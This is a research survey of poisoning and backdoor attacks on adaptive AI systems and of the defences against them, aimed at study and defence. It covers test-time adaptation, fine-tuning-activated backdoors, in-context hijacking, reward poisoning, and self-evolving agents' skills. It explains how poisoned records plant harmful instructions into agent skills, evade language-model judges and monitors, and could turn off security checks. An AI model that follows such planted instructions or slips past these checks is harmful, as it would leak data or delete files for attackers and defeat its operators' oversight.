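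Some models continue training after release. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to each batch of unlabelled inputs, for example to cope with a new camera. It may rescale its features using the batch average and train itself to give more confident answers. An attacker can manipulate this process through the input data, even if the published model is clean.

Suppose a model subtracts the batch average from a feature and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B otherwise. Three users' pictures have values of 2, 1 and 0, so the average is 1 and the first picture's result is +1. If an attacker adds a picture with a value of 9, the average rises to 3. The first picture's result falls to −1, so the model puts it in class B even though the picture itself hasn't changed.

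An attack this crude would push other pictures into class B too, and the service might notice. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, made the attack selective, so that only pictures marked with a trigger get the wrong label. Their attacker has the published model but cannot see other users' pictures and doesn't know how the service adapts. The attacker repeatedly divides their own pictures at random into three groups, which stand in for marked pictures, other users' pictures and the altered pictures the attacker will submit. The attacker runs these mixed batches through the published model and adjusts the alterations until the stand-ins for marked pictures get the chosen label and the stand-ins for other users' pictures keep their usual labels.

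As in FAB, the attacker practises on simulations because they don't know the real situation. Here the simulation covers how pictures in a batch affect one another rather than the later change in the model's weights. The attack still transferred well, succeeding on 67% to 97% of marked pictures across three image collections, two triggers and five adaptation methods, compared with under 4% without an attack.

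The attacker's two aims, getting the wrong label and disguising the attack, conflicted in 99.9% of optimisation steps. In one comparison, adding the two aims together gave 37.7% success, while a method that put the wrong label first and disguise second reached 91.0%.

Filtering out uncertain inputs did not help, because the model was more confident about the attacker's pictures than about ordinary ones. Using medians instead of averages still left the attack's success rate at about 80%. Averaging the model's weights over time worked best, cutting the rate to about 13%, but the attacker raised it to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping the altered pictures.

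The attack works only if the attacker's pictures are in the same batch as the victim's and the trigger has been added to the victim's picture. A service that never mixed customers in a batch would presumably avoid it. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, on federated systems, in which the attacker feeds poisoned inputs to one device as it adapts, and the device's update spreads the damage to everyone who shares the model.

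### What an auditor can check

The obvious check for FAB is to fine-tune the model briefly and test it again. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the hidden behaviour appears within a few hundred steps. If 12.7% of answers contain an advertisement, as in the default code experiment, someone who reads 50 answers has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one advertisement.

An auditor who tried only LoRA could easily miss the advertisement. After LoRA fine-tuning on code, the model produced it in 0.2% of answers, so a test of 50 answers would have only about a one in ten chance of revealing it. A user who fine-tuned with default settings would then see it in one of every eight answers. A trial should therefore use several datasets, optimisers and step sizes, and the user should also test the final model. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a toolkit for testing safeguards in this way and applies nine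 kinds of tampering to 21 open models.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found two quicker checks. Rounding the 1B model's weights to 4 bits made the advertisement appear in 91.8% of answers, and adding enough random noise made it appear in 99.1%. Both checks also exposed a version trained without the noise term. This fits the idea of a safe spot with harmful surroundings, since almost any large enough change to the weights moves the model out of it. Smaller changes did not, such as rounding to 8 bits, which left the rate at 0.4%. The checks may be less reliable against an attacker who expects them and trains the model to behave normally after rounding or added noise.

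Trial fine-tuning is much less effective at detecting a backdoor that also needs a trigger. The satellite encoder reached 92.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, and an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong. FAB can also hide a behaviour that needs both fine-tuning and a keyword in the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that identified the trigger prompts in all eight backdoored models tested. Training a backdoor to evade the detector also made the backdoor hard to learn. Those backdoors needed only a trigger, so an auditor would probably have to run the detector on a fine-tuned copy to catch one that stays dormant until fine-tuning.

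Checking where a model came from could prevent many of these attacks, with the same limits as for learned optimisers. But people may trust a stranger's version if it performs better. Gloaguen and colleagues made a FAB model that scored 48% on a test of Galician, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. After medical fine-tuning, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

There is little direct evidence on provenance checks, but the MIMIC results show that a trusted copy helps. When MIMIC cleaned the released encoder using a clean one as the reference, the backdoor returned to 19.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 47.5% when the reference was a pruned copy of the suspect encoder. However, a user who has a clean encoder could fine-tune that one instead.

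### Guarding the training run

Lee and colleagues propose LookAhead, a defence that needs no trusted copy. A FAB attacker has to make the released model behave safely, so the user can record that behaviour and protect it. LookAhead stores the model's responses to 50 harmful requests, along with a harmless version of each request. Before every training step, it estimates the weights the step would produce. It adds a penalty if those weights would make a recorded response less likely than at release for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless version.

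On a 4B language model, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests to 61.5%, while LookAhead kept it at 1.0%. With LookAhead, the model refused 2.0% of harmless requests and did slightly better at mathematics than without it. Adding the recorded responses to the training data also stopped the attack, but the model then refused 44% of harmless requests. For agents, LookAhead kept the average rate of harmful actions between 0% and 14.2%.

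The defence depends on the quality of its recorded examples. For an agent that reads screens, replacing half of the examples with harmful ones raised harmful actions from 6.4% to 49.1%. A list of harmful requests might not protect against hidden advertising at all. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects LookAhead and includes it in the simulated fine-tuning, which would be the natural next step.

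Developers can use the same kind of search before release to find weights that make harmful training fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents such safeguards against dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and reports that they are compatible with harmless fine-tuning on economics. But Gloaguen and colleagues, citing earlier work by Qi and colleagues, point out that meta-learned defences are brittle when users fine-tune differently from the way developers simulated. The survey by Li and colleagues finds similar problems in other pre-release defences. With one, RepNoise, even a small change in step size can make the protection collapse.

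FAB is also brittle, but brittleness matters less to an attacker than to a defender. FAB does harm even if it activates for only a small share of the people who download the model. A safeguard has to withstand every training setting, because someone who wants to remove it can keep trying settings until one works.

A defence against one attack can make another attack more effective. Vaccine is meant to protect models from harmful fine-tuning, but when Li and colleagues applied it to a 1B Llama model and then attacked the model with BadEdit, the backdoor's success rate on one task rose from 20.7% to 40.0%.

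## Can the learning that happens inside a prompt be hijacked?

A FAB model becomes harmful when training changes its weights. In-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, does not change the weights, but an attacker who can write to the prompt may still corrupt what the model learns.

Researchers often study this with linear regression, where they know the right answer exactly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on prompts that each contained a small regression problem. For each prompt, a program randomly drew a hidden list of 20 numbers, w, and 40 inputs, each also a list of 20 numbers. It labelled each input xᵢ with yᵢ = w · xᵢ. The transformer read the 40 labelled examples and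 a new input x, and had to predict w · x.

Because w changes with every prompt, the transformer has to learn a procedure for getting from examples to a prediction, rather than memorise answers. In that sense, it has learned a learning algorithm. The error on the new input is the outer objective, so this training is meta-learning in the strict sense, unlike the training of a language model.

For a very simple transformer, the procedure is known. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the prompt. With a single layer of a simplified version called linear attention, and only one number per input, the trained model's prediction is essentially

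prediction = x × (x₁y₁ + … + x_M y_M)/M

where M is the number of examples. This is one step of gradient descent. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is minus the average of xᵢyᵢ, so a step of size 1 sets w to that average.

### One example can set the answer

Suppose the prompt has ten examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2. The average of xᵢyᵢ is 2, so the model predicts 2 for a new input of 1. If an attacker changes one label from 2 to 82, the sum of the products rises from 20 to 100 and the model predicts 10. To force any other prediction t, the attacker sets that label to 10t − 18. Changing the example's input from 1 to 41 and leaving its label at 2 also gives 10, because the prediction depends only on the product of the example's input and label.

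Anwar and colleagues proved that this attack works for inputs of any length. By replacing any one example, an attacker can force the single-layer model to make exactly the prediction they want. They can draw the new example's input from the usual distribution and calculate the label, or choose any nonzero label and calculate the input. The proof involves solving one linear equation, as in the ten-example case. The result holds at every stage of training, so training the model for longer does not remove the weakness.

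The attacker needs to know the model's weights, the other examples and the new input. The theorem also sets no limit on how unusual the false example can be, and a label of 82 among nine 2s would be easy to spot. The model is vulnerable because its procedure does not discard outliers. If it took the median of the ten products instead of the average, it would still predict 2. Ordinary least squares, the standard hand-designed method for linear regression, has a similar weakness.

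### Larger transformers

The researchers also trained eight-layer transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. No simple formula describes what these models do, so the attack searches by gradient descent. It picks some examples at random, sets them to zero, and adjusts them until the prediction approaches the attacker's target.

Altering the input of one example brought the prediction very close to the target, on average over 1,000 prompts. Altering labels was less effective and generally required changing the labels of several examples, whereas one label is enough for the single-layer model.

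Longer prompts made the models more robust to a fixed number of altered examples, but not to a fixed proportion. The averaging rule behaves the same way. With 100 examples instead of ten, one label of 82 raises the prediction only to 2.8, but ten such labels raise it to 10 again.

Anwar and colleagues next tested whether an attack prepared on one transformer worked on another that differed only in its random seed, which sets the starting weights. Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but transfer worsened as models grew larger, even though the larger models performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. The researchers infer that large transformers may learn different in-context algorithms even when they share an architecture and training procedure. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, since the models could also be running the same algorithm with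 their weights arranged differently.

Attacks calculated for the single-layer model made the GPT-2-style models predict wrongly, but rarely produced the number the attacker wanted. This suggests that the larger models don't just take one step of gradient descent, and that an attacker without white-box access could spoil a prediction more easily than control it. Support-set poisoning calculated on a stand-in model also did only part of its usual damage.

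### Training on hijacked prompts

Adversarial training made the GPT-2-style models much harder to hijack. The models trained on prompts in which a short version of the attack had altered one or three examples. Some trained this way from the start for 500,000 steps, while others had 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 of adversarial training. Both schedules worked about equally well, so a developer could harden a finished model.

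Models trained against attacks on three examples also gained considerable protection against attacks on seven, especially when the attacks altered inputs. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts only slightly, while training against altered labels reduced it somewhat more. Each kind of training gave only modest protection against the other kind of attack.

The result surprised Anwar and colleagues because mathematicians have found it hard to design efficient regression methods that withstand such corruption. They advise caution because linear regression is a simple task. The tests also don't prove robustness, so a stronger search for attacks might still succeed. Theoretical results have begun to appear for some simple tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) covers classification of data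 in bell-shaped clusters.

### True examples can mislead too

A prompt can mislead a model even if everything in it is true. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three sizes of GPT-2 to name the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport. All three answered correctly at first. The researchers then added a true sentence before the question, saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, and repeated it until the answer changed to basketball. This took two repetitions for the 12-layer model, eight for the 24-layer model and eleven for the 36-layer model.

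To explain this, they analysed a simpler task in which a straight boundary separates two classes. The boundary varies from prompt to prompt around an average position, so the transformer can remember the average and answer fairly well without any examples. The attacker takes a copy of the input the transformer must classify, moves it just across the boundary, labels it correctly for that side, and fills the prompt with duplicates of this example.

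Li and colleagues treat a linear transformer with L layers as L steps of gradient descent that start from the remembered boundary. The best size for each step is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in each training prompt. They prove that the error rate is at most

c₁ − c₂(1 − a/L)^L

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a is Nd/n, where N is the number of misleading copies and d is the length of each input.

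A deeper model therefore has a lower limit on its error, but the benefit soon levels off. If a is 0.5, the term (1 − a/L)^L is 0.5 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and never exceeds 0.61. In experiments with trained linear transformers, deeper models resisted better, but accuracy still fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the number of copies grew.

In both studies, the effect of an attack depends on its size relative to the number of examples the model trained on. In Li and colleagues' formula, doubling both N and n changes nothing. Anwar and colleagues changed the lengths of the training and test prompts together and found that altering a fixed proportion of the examples did about the same damage at every length.

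The two studies disagree about depth, since Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. This may be because Anwar and colleagues searched for the most harmful examples for each model, while the classification study used the same copies near the boundary for every model. Depth might help against a fixed attack but not against one tailored to the model. The models in the classification study could also use a remembered answer, whereas in the regression study w averaged zero, so the examples were the only source of information. The Nadal test can't settle whether depth helps, because the larger versions of GPT-2 have wider layers as well as more of them.

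In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) derive that, for linear attention, the shift in tasks a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the size of its attention heads. They report qualitative support from tests on 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. But their theorem concerns prompts that pose unfamiliar kinds of task, and doesn't show that a large model would resist altered examples.

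### When the examples are rewards

In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent can also learn from a prompt that records its past actions and the rewards that followed. Each new action and reward extends the prompt, so an attacker who falsifies rewards can mislead the agent even after its training has ended.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović studied this in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026), using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from many tasks to predict the best action from such a record. In their main test, the agent plays five slot machines 500 times in total. Each machine has an average payout between 0 and 1, and individual payouts vary around it. They measure regret, the total payout lost by not always playing the best machine. An agent choosing at random would have a regret of about 167.

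The attacker can falsify about 40% of the rewards by adding or subtracting a set amount for each of the five machines. The budget is a soft limit of 3 on the combined size of these amounts (the square root of the sum of their squares), enforced by a penalty during the attacker's training.

That budget is large enough to make the best machine look like the worst. If the best machine pays 0.9 on average and the attacker subtracts 3 from 40% of its payouts, which uses the whole budget, its apparent average falls to 0.9 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3. One common remedy is to ignore the highest 40% and the lowest 40% of a machine's payouts. In this example, that would raise the estimate to only about 0.57, still low enough for a worse machine to look better.

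In the defence, AT-DPT, each of 200 training tasks had its own attacker. Over 20 rounds, the attackers learned to reduce the agent's true rewards, while the agent learned to identify the truly best action from the falsified record.

The table compares regret for AT-DPT, ordinary DPT, Thompson sampling and UCB. The last two are standard methods that balance trying uncertain machines against playing the apparent best. Their robust versions are designed for corrupted rewards, and the researchers tuned them for the test.

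| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random false amounts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT's regret also stayed low, between 23.8 and 29.8, against attackers trained on the other methods. A version trained against an attacker budget of only 1 had a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3. But AT-DPT had no advantage when the false amounts were random, so its protection seems specific to attackers who try to do harm.

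The attackers in the table follow a fixed plan. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are transformers that observe the agent's choices and true rewards and adjust in response. Against these, the AT-DPT trained only on fixed attackers had a regret of 88.1, no better than robust UCB at 85.1. A version trained on adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1. However, its regret was higher than the first version's against fixed attackers (38.0 compared with 22.8) and without an attack (21.3 compared with 13.8).

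The defence therefore held against adaptive attackers only when its training included them. Even then, each agent faced only attackers that had trained alongside another copy of it with a different random seed. A real attacker might be able to train against the finished agent itself, which would be a harder test. This may matter little here, because the agent has only four layers and hijacking attacks on small regression transformers transferred well between seeds.

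In a grid world with two goals, AT-DPT collected an average reward of 242 under attack, compared with 144 for DPT. Without an attack, it again did worse than DPT, collecting 267 compared with 307. The method also needs someone to supply the best action for every training task. When 30% of the supplied actions in the slot-machine test were only second best, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

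### From small models to deployed ones

Tabular foundation models, which also learn from synthetic tasks, are the deployed models most similar to these small transformers. In the attack on two of them, TabICL and TabPFN, adding one to three mislabelled copies of a row flips the model's prediction for that row. Alparslan compares this attack with the theorem about single-layer transformers. The attack on the tabular models is easier in one respect, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

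The attacks differ in how a false example gains influence. In regression, an attacker can write a label as large as 82. In a table with two classes, the only false label is the other class, so the position of the false row matters more. Nassiri and colleagues falsified labels in 2,000 records of network traffic without targeting any particular prediction. With 5% of the labels false, both TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL still classified over 99% of test records correctly. At 20%, accuracy was 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested a single mislabelled row at the centre of a class, and Alparslan reports that it hardly changed accuracy. A mislabelled exact copy of the target row does far more harm, but only to the prediction for that row.

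Correctly labelled copies also influence predictions. In Alparslan's experiments, adding a single copy of the target row with its true label corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. No single false copy flipped the prediction for a row that already had a genuine duplicate in the table. Searching for duplicates before each prediction catches exact copies and raised an alarm for only 2% of rows when there was no attack, but it would miss a false row that merely resembled the target. Alparslan also recommends logging the rows used for each prediction, because an attacker can delete a false row afterwards.

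A defender can put protective examples in the context as well. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against evasion that gradually replaces the labelled rows in the context with versions altered by an attack. This raised a model's accuracy on altered loan records from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing its weights, and worked better than adversarial fine-tuning, though the best adversarially trained conventional model reached 81.5%. The defence needs a context that attackers cannot alter, so it doesn't solve poisoning.

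For language models, the evidence is less direct. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 study that hijacked language models by adding optimised text to the examples in their prompts, but today's models are far more capable. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested state-of-the-art models by putting irrelevant text before benchmark questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right, even when the text was meaningless made-up words. The affected questions mostly differed between models.

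Nobody chose that text to produce a particular answer, so the experiment shows instability rather than hijacking. But it suggests that a test of average accuracy could miss a successful attack on a few questions, as it would for the tables. The differences between models resemble the poor transfer between large regression transformers, though the cause may be unrelated.

The small experiments show that training a model to learn from examples doesn't by itself teach it to reject false ones, and that adversarial training can help. They don't measure how many examples an attacker would have to alter to mislead a current language model, which can also draw on general knowledge. The attacker may not need to alter examples, because the model reads instructions in the same prompt. A false example or instruction normally stops having an effect once it leaves the prompt, unless an agent has stored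 it for later use.

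## Can attackers steer agents that rewrite their own prompts and skills?

Self-evolving agents carry lessons from one job to the next, so a false lesson can outlast the conversation that produced it.

### A language model as the update rule

Suppose a company has an agent that repairs spreadsheets. After every batch of jobs, a language model reads the records of what the agent did and how well each job went, then writes or edits a skill. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a job seems to call for it. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the agent the "solver" and the language model the "evolver".

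In simplified form, each round of improvement in the scheme of Gong and colleagues has three steps:

candidates = U(S, X)

Δ = the candidate selected using J

S_new = S with Δ applied

S is the agent's stored state, X its recent experience, U the updater and J the evaluator. A learned optimiser works from gradients, whereas here U is a language model that reads a written record and edits text. A person can read those edits, which is an advantage over a file of weights. But the updater's input is also text, so anyone whose words end up in the record can try to influence what the updater writes.

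In many systems, S changes from round to round while U and J stay as their developers wrote them. In these systems, a bad skill, such as Gong and colleagues' saved trick for bypassing a permission check, affects only the jobs where that skill applies. But if an agent changes its procedure for admitting skills so that the security check no longer runs, every later skill can come in unchecked. Gong and colleagues call a change to the procedure updater revision.

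*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise their updater, and notes that several methods given that name keep their updater fixed. *SIR-Agent* (2026) lists a few systems with an editable improvement procedure, including Hyperagents, MetaSkill-Evolve and Skill∞.

### Real scores and fake ones

The simplest version of the loop rewrites only a prompt. A prompt optimiser runs a model on a batch of queries and scores the answers. It then shows the queries, answers and scores to a language model, which writes a better system prompt (the standing instructions that the first model receives before every query). *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, October 2025) compares attackers who control the queries with attackers who control the scores.

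They ran an optimiser called TextGrad for 50 rounds on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with harmful requests as the training queries. They then measured how often the model complied with 300 other harmful requests. The table gives the worst result from any round, because a developer might stop optimising after any round. The published figures are rounded, so some rises differ by a point from the gap between the columns.

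| What the attacker controls | Score the optimiser receives | Harmful answers at the start | Worst round | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% | 18 |
| Queries and score | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% | 48 |
| Queries with fake scores | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | 23 |
| Queries with fake scores | Correctness | 8% | 56% | 48 |
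| Fake-score attack with 10% harmful queries | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Queries with fake scores, defence on | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | 7 |

Harmful queries alone did no damage when the optimiser used the helpfulness score. After the first batch, its prompts instructed the model to put safety first, apparently because the scoring model gave harmful answers low helpfulness scores. A correctness score gave less protection, so a developer who chooses a score that measures performance more narrowly may unknowingly remove a safeguard.

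The fake-reward attack needs no access to the scoring system. The attacker adds text to their own queries that looks like a score for the answer, with high scores on queries the model is likely to answer harmfully and low scores on the rest. Because the optimiser reads everything as one long text, it treats the fake scores as real and writes a prompt that encourages harmful answers. The attacker can find suitable queries by trying them on the public product.

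The defence marks where each query begins and ends, so that the optimiser can recognise the fake score as part of the query. This cut the rise in harmful answers from 23 points to 7. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without fake scores, so the defence had little drawback beyond some extra text. No test combined the defence with the correctness score, where the attack was strongest. An attacker might also forge the marks.

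GPT-4.1 is an old model, and most of these runs used only harmful queries. The run with 10% harmful queries is more realistic, but it has no matching run without fake scores, so the attack may not have caused the whole 10-point rise.

### What makes a bad lesson stick

An attacker who cannot reach the score may still be able to add records. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) studies an attack called PoisonedEvolution, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of a system that pools records from many people. The attacker can read the current skill, but not other users' records or the evolver's prompt.

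SkillClaw pools sessions from many users and sends the revised skills back to all of them. In tests on this system, poisoning three of 30 records got the attacker's instruction into the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% to 100% across the six language models used to rewrite the skills. The instructions included sending out confidential data, deleting source files and turning off security checks. The tests used harmless stand-ins for these, and nobody executed them.

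The attack exploits an evolver's job of finding steps that recur and seem to explain success. One poisoned record among 30 worked in only 5 of 25 trials, perhaps because a strange step that appears once looks like an accident. Two records worked in 21 trials and three in all 25. Three still worked in 22 of 25 trials when the pool grew to 100 records, so repetition seems to matter more than the attacker's share of the pool. Presenting the step as the reason the job succeeded also helped. It then reached the skill in 25 of 25 trials, compared with 8 of 25 when the attacker merely inserted it at one point in a record.

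The same attack worked less often on Trace2Skill, in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Trace2Skill analyses failed jobs separately, so the attacker has to present the harmful step as the missing fix. That is plausible for a change of software source, but much less so for turning off security checks. That step got into the skill 18.7% of the time on Trace2Skill, compared with 97.3% on SkillClaw.

These figures measure only whether the instruction reached the skill file. Lin and colleagues point out that, for the attack to succeed, the agent must then load the skill, follow the instruction and produce the intended result. In one of their early experiments, a revised attack raised the rate at which the evolver wrote the instruction into a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent never loaded that instruction.

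Their own attack, BadEvolve (November 2026), covers all four stages. The attacker can add only 20 tasks, each with a reference answer, to the set the agent learns from. The victim's agent then produces the poisoned records by doing those tasks. The goal is a backdoor that makes the agent add the attacker's chosen behaviour to its answer. To find effective wording, the attacker runs a private copy of the self-improvement system and proposes changes, scores them and keeps or rejects them, in the same kind of loop the target uses.

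Across four self-improvement systems and three benchmarks, BadEvolve succeeded 79.6% of the time on average, ranging from 59.3% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. In a harder version, where the trigger had to make the agent answer wrongly, it made 80.0% of previously correct answers wrong with one model and 54.1% with another.

The attacker has to know which self-improvement system the victim uses, but not which language model. When Lin and colleagues prepared the tasks on models other than the victim's, the attack's success rate still averaged 84.6%. Poisoned photographs transferred much less well between feature networks in few-shot learning. Plain-language instructions may transfer better because they are not fitted to one network's features.

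### True records, false lesson

*SkillPoison*, an October 2026 attack, extends the use of badly chosen but unaltered examples from photographs to skills. Every record describes a job that the agent actually did correctly.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The rule "if they share nearly all their words, answer yes" works for many pairs, but fails for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". An attacker could collect only jobs in which the rule happened to give the right answer. An evolver that rewrites the agent's skills based on those jobs might save the rule without the conditions that make it safe.

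*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose up to 15 successful records for building a skill and attach notes that credit the success to a rule of the attacker's choice. The attacker cannot change the records. The paper tests two skill-building systems on three tasks and counts an error as a success for the attack only if the agent was right without the attack and the error can be traced to the planted rule.

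| Task | System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | AutoSkill | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Trace2Skill | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | AutoSkill | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Trace2Skill | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
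| Write data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Write data-analysis code | Trace2Skill | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 95.71% is the best of six results. The attacker also has unusually strong access, choosing and annotating the records rather than just adding three to a shared pool. With only five records, success on Trace2Skill fell to between 14% and 34%.

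The records passed checks of both their answers and their wording, as expected when each record is true. Testing the finished skill would be more effective. It would easily reveal a fall from 78.6% to 3.8% on a yes-or-no question, although a short test might miss the smaller losses on code.

In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues tried two earlier attacks, with nine attempts on each system. PoisonedEvolution never got its complete instruction into a skill, even on Trace2Skill, where its original paper reported 61.5%. *SkillJack*, an attack from August, succeeded three times on Trace2Skill and never on AutoSkill. Yet in the main experiment, PoisonedEvolution reached 93.6% on the sentence-meaning task with Trace2Skill. Success evidently depends heavily on the set-up and the lesson the attacker wants to plant, so these percentages are not good forecasts for other systems.

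### What a summary leaves out

A record of a job might include an instruction from an unfamiliar web page to send every finished report to an outside address. A skill made from that record might contain only the instruction "back up finished reports to the archive service". This looks like company procedure because it leaves out the web page, the odd request and the fact that no employee asked for it.

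The instruction also gains authority by becoming part of a skill. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) contrasts this with memory poisoning, in which an agent retrieves a bad record as background information. A trusted evolver writes the skill, and the agent loads it as guidance on how to work. Chen and colleagues write that "authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance". A check of the file's origin would find nothing wrong, because the company's own system wrote it.

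In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the attack is to detect once poisoned records have been turned into skills. Their attacker can get records into the agent's history, for example through a shared pool or a compromised dataset, but cannot edit the skills. The records describe harmful actions in ordinary business language. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the records, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX made from them. A detector that searches for suspicious word patterns flagged 44.6% of the records and 11.0% of the skills.

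Part of this drop may occur because some of the 264 skills that SkillX made from 65 records contain no harmful step. If each record passed its harmful step to just one skill, even a perfect detector would flag only about a quarter of the skills. The other system, Anything2Skill, gives a cleaner comparison because it made 30 skills from 27 records. For that system, the judge's detection rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Anything2Skill made no skills from records that described the same actions in openly malicious words.

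Harmless-looking names and descriptions seem to explain some of the evasion. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description.

The attack succeeded on 56.2% of 32 targeted tasks with SkillX and 89.2% of 65 with Anything2Skill. Both figures call for caution. Ying and colleagues count a success when the system selects a skill that a combination of the same two detectors flags as harmful. A skill that both detectors missed would not count, so the figures do not measure undetected attacks. An unusually large share of the skills also came from poisoned records, 305 of 356 in SkillX and all 30 in Anything2Skill. In Anything2Skill, a search returned a harmful skill for 95% of harmless tasks too.

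Most of the attack's effect remained after the researchers deleted the original records. On 25 tasks with SkillX, the attack succeeded ten times before the deletion and eight times after, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the skills are stored in a separate library. The PoisonedEvolution and SkillPoison studies did not test deletion.

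### Checking where a lesson came from

A provenance record links each skill to the jobs, users and earlier skills behind it. Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule based on such records. It accepts a lesson only if at least three users and three separate clusters of records support it, and no single source supplies most of the evidence. Near-identical wording in the evidence counts against the lesson. The rule blocked all 25 poisoned lessons that came from a single cluster and accepted a genuine lesson supported by five varied sessions.

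One genuine lesson is too few to show how much useful learning the rule would block. The rule would presumably reject anything that only one expert user knows how to do. An attacker with several accounts could imitate independent users, and SkillPoison might get past the rule if its genuine records came from different people.

A system can also check what an agent writes down before the agent acts on it. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for agents that share a memory, each new record starts as tentative. It is accepted only if it comes from a trusted source or has enough confidence behind it, is still in date, does not lose out to a conflicting record, and does not depend on anything that is being withdrawn. The agent cannot take an irreversible step, such as paying a refund, while a record is still tentative.

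On 90 scripted cases, MemTX completed 76% to 96% of tasks correctly, depending on the language model. It beat eight alternatives on four of the five models and came a close second on the strongest, GPT-5.5. In 24 separate refund scenarios, it was the only method that prevented all harm on every model. It allowed legitimate actions about as often as the alternatives and used at most 14% more tokens.

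In one group of test cases, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, and every method, including MemTX, failed all of them. This weakness matters for skills because an evolver that turns records into skills rewrites information in a similar way. The tests covered faults such as stale updates and polluted tool results, but not an attacker who shapes records so that they become skills.

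A similarly named system, *MemTxn* (2026), accepts an update only if its cited evidence supports it. In tests, it accepted all 60 valid updates and rejected all 179 invalid ones. But a false record can support a false update, and *MemTxn* does not claim that accepted updates are true.

### Checking each change

Gong and colleagues recommend that whoever approves a change should be separate from whatever proposed it. One independent check is to test the new skill on jobs the evolver has not used. This would probably catch SkillPoison on the sentence tasks, but not a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact.

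BadEvolve provides direct evidence that attackers can steer agents that rewrite their own prompts and skills. One of its targets, SkillOpt, accepts a change only if performance on held-out tasks does not fall, but the attack still succeeded between 66.7% and 100% of the time. The guard that compares losses can likewise miss manipulation of a learned optimiser if the manipulation does not worsen the loss it measures.

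Another language model can read each new skill before it enters the library. In the SkillJack study, this review blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned SkillX skills. Attacks then succeeded on one of 15 tasks, but that sample is too small to show much about how well the review works. Gong and colleagues warn that a second checker is not independent if it misses the same things as the first. The SkillJack review may have had this problem, because Ying and colleagues used the same language model to write and judge the skills.

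A monitor can check what the agent does instead of relying on the skill's description. A monitor with a fixed list of risky actions stopped all attacks on the same 15 tasks, but two attacks got through when the researchers combined it with the review. They suggest that removing some skills led the system to choose others, whose actions were not on the monitor's list. They did not measure how often the monitor would block legitimate work.

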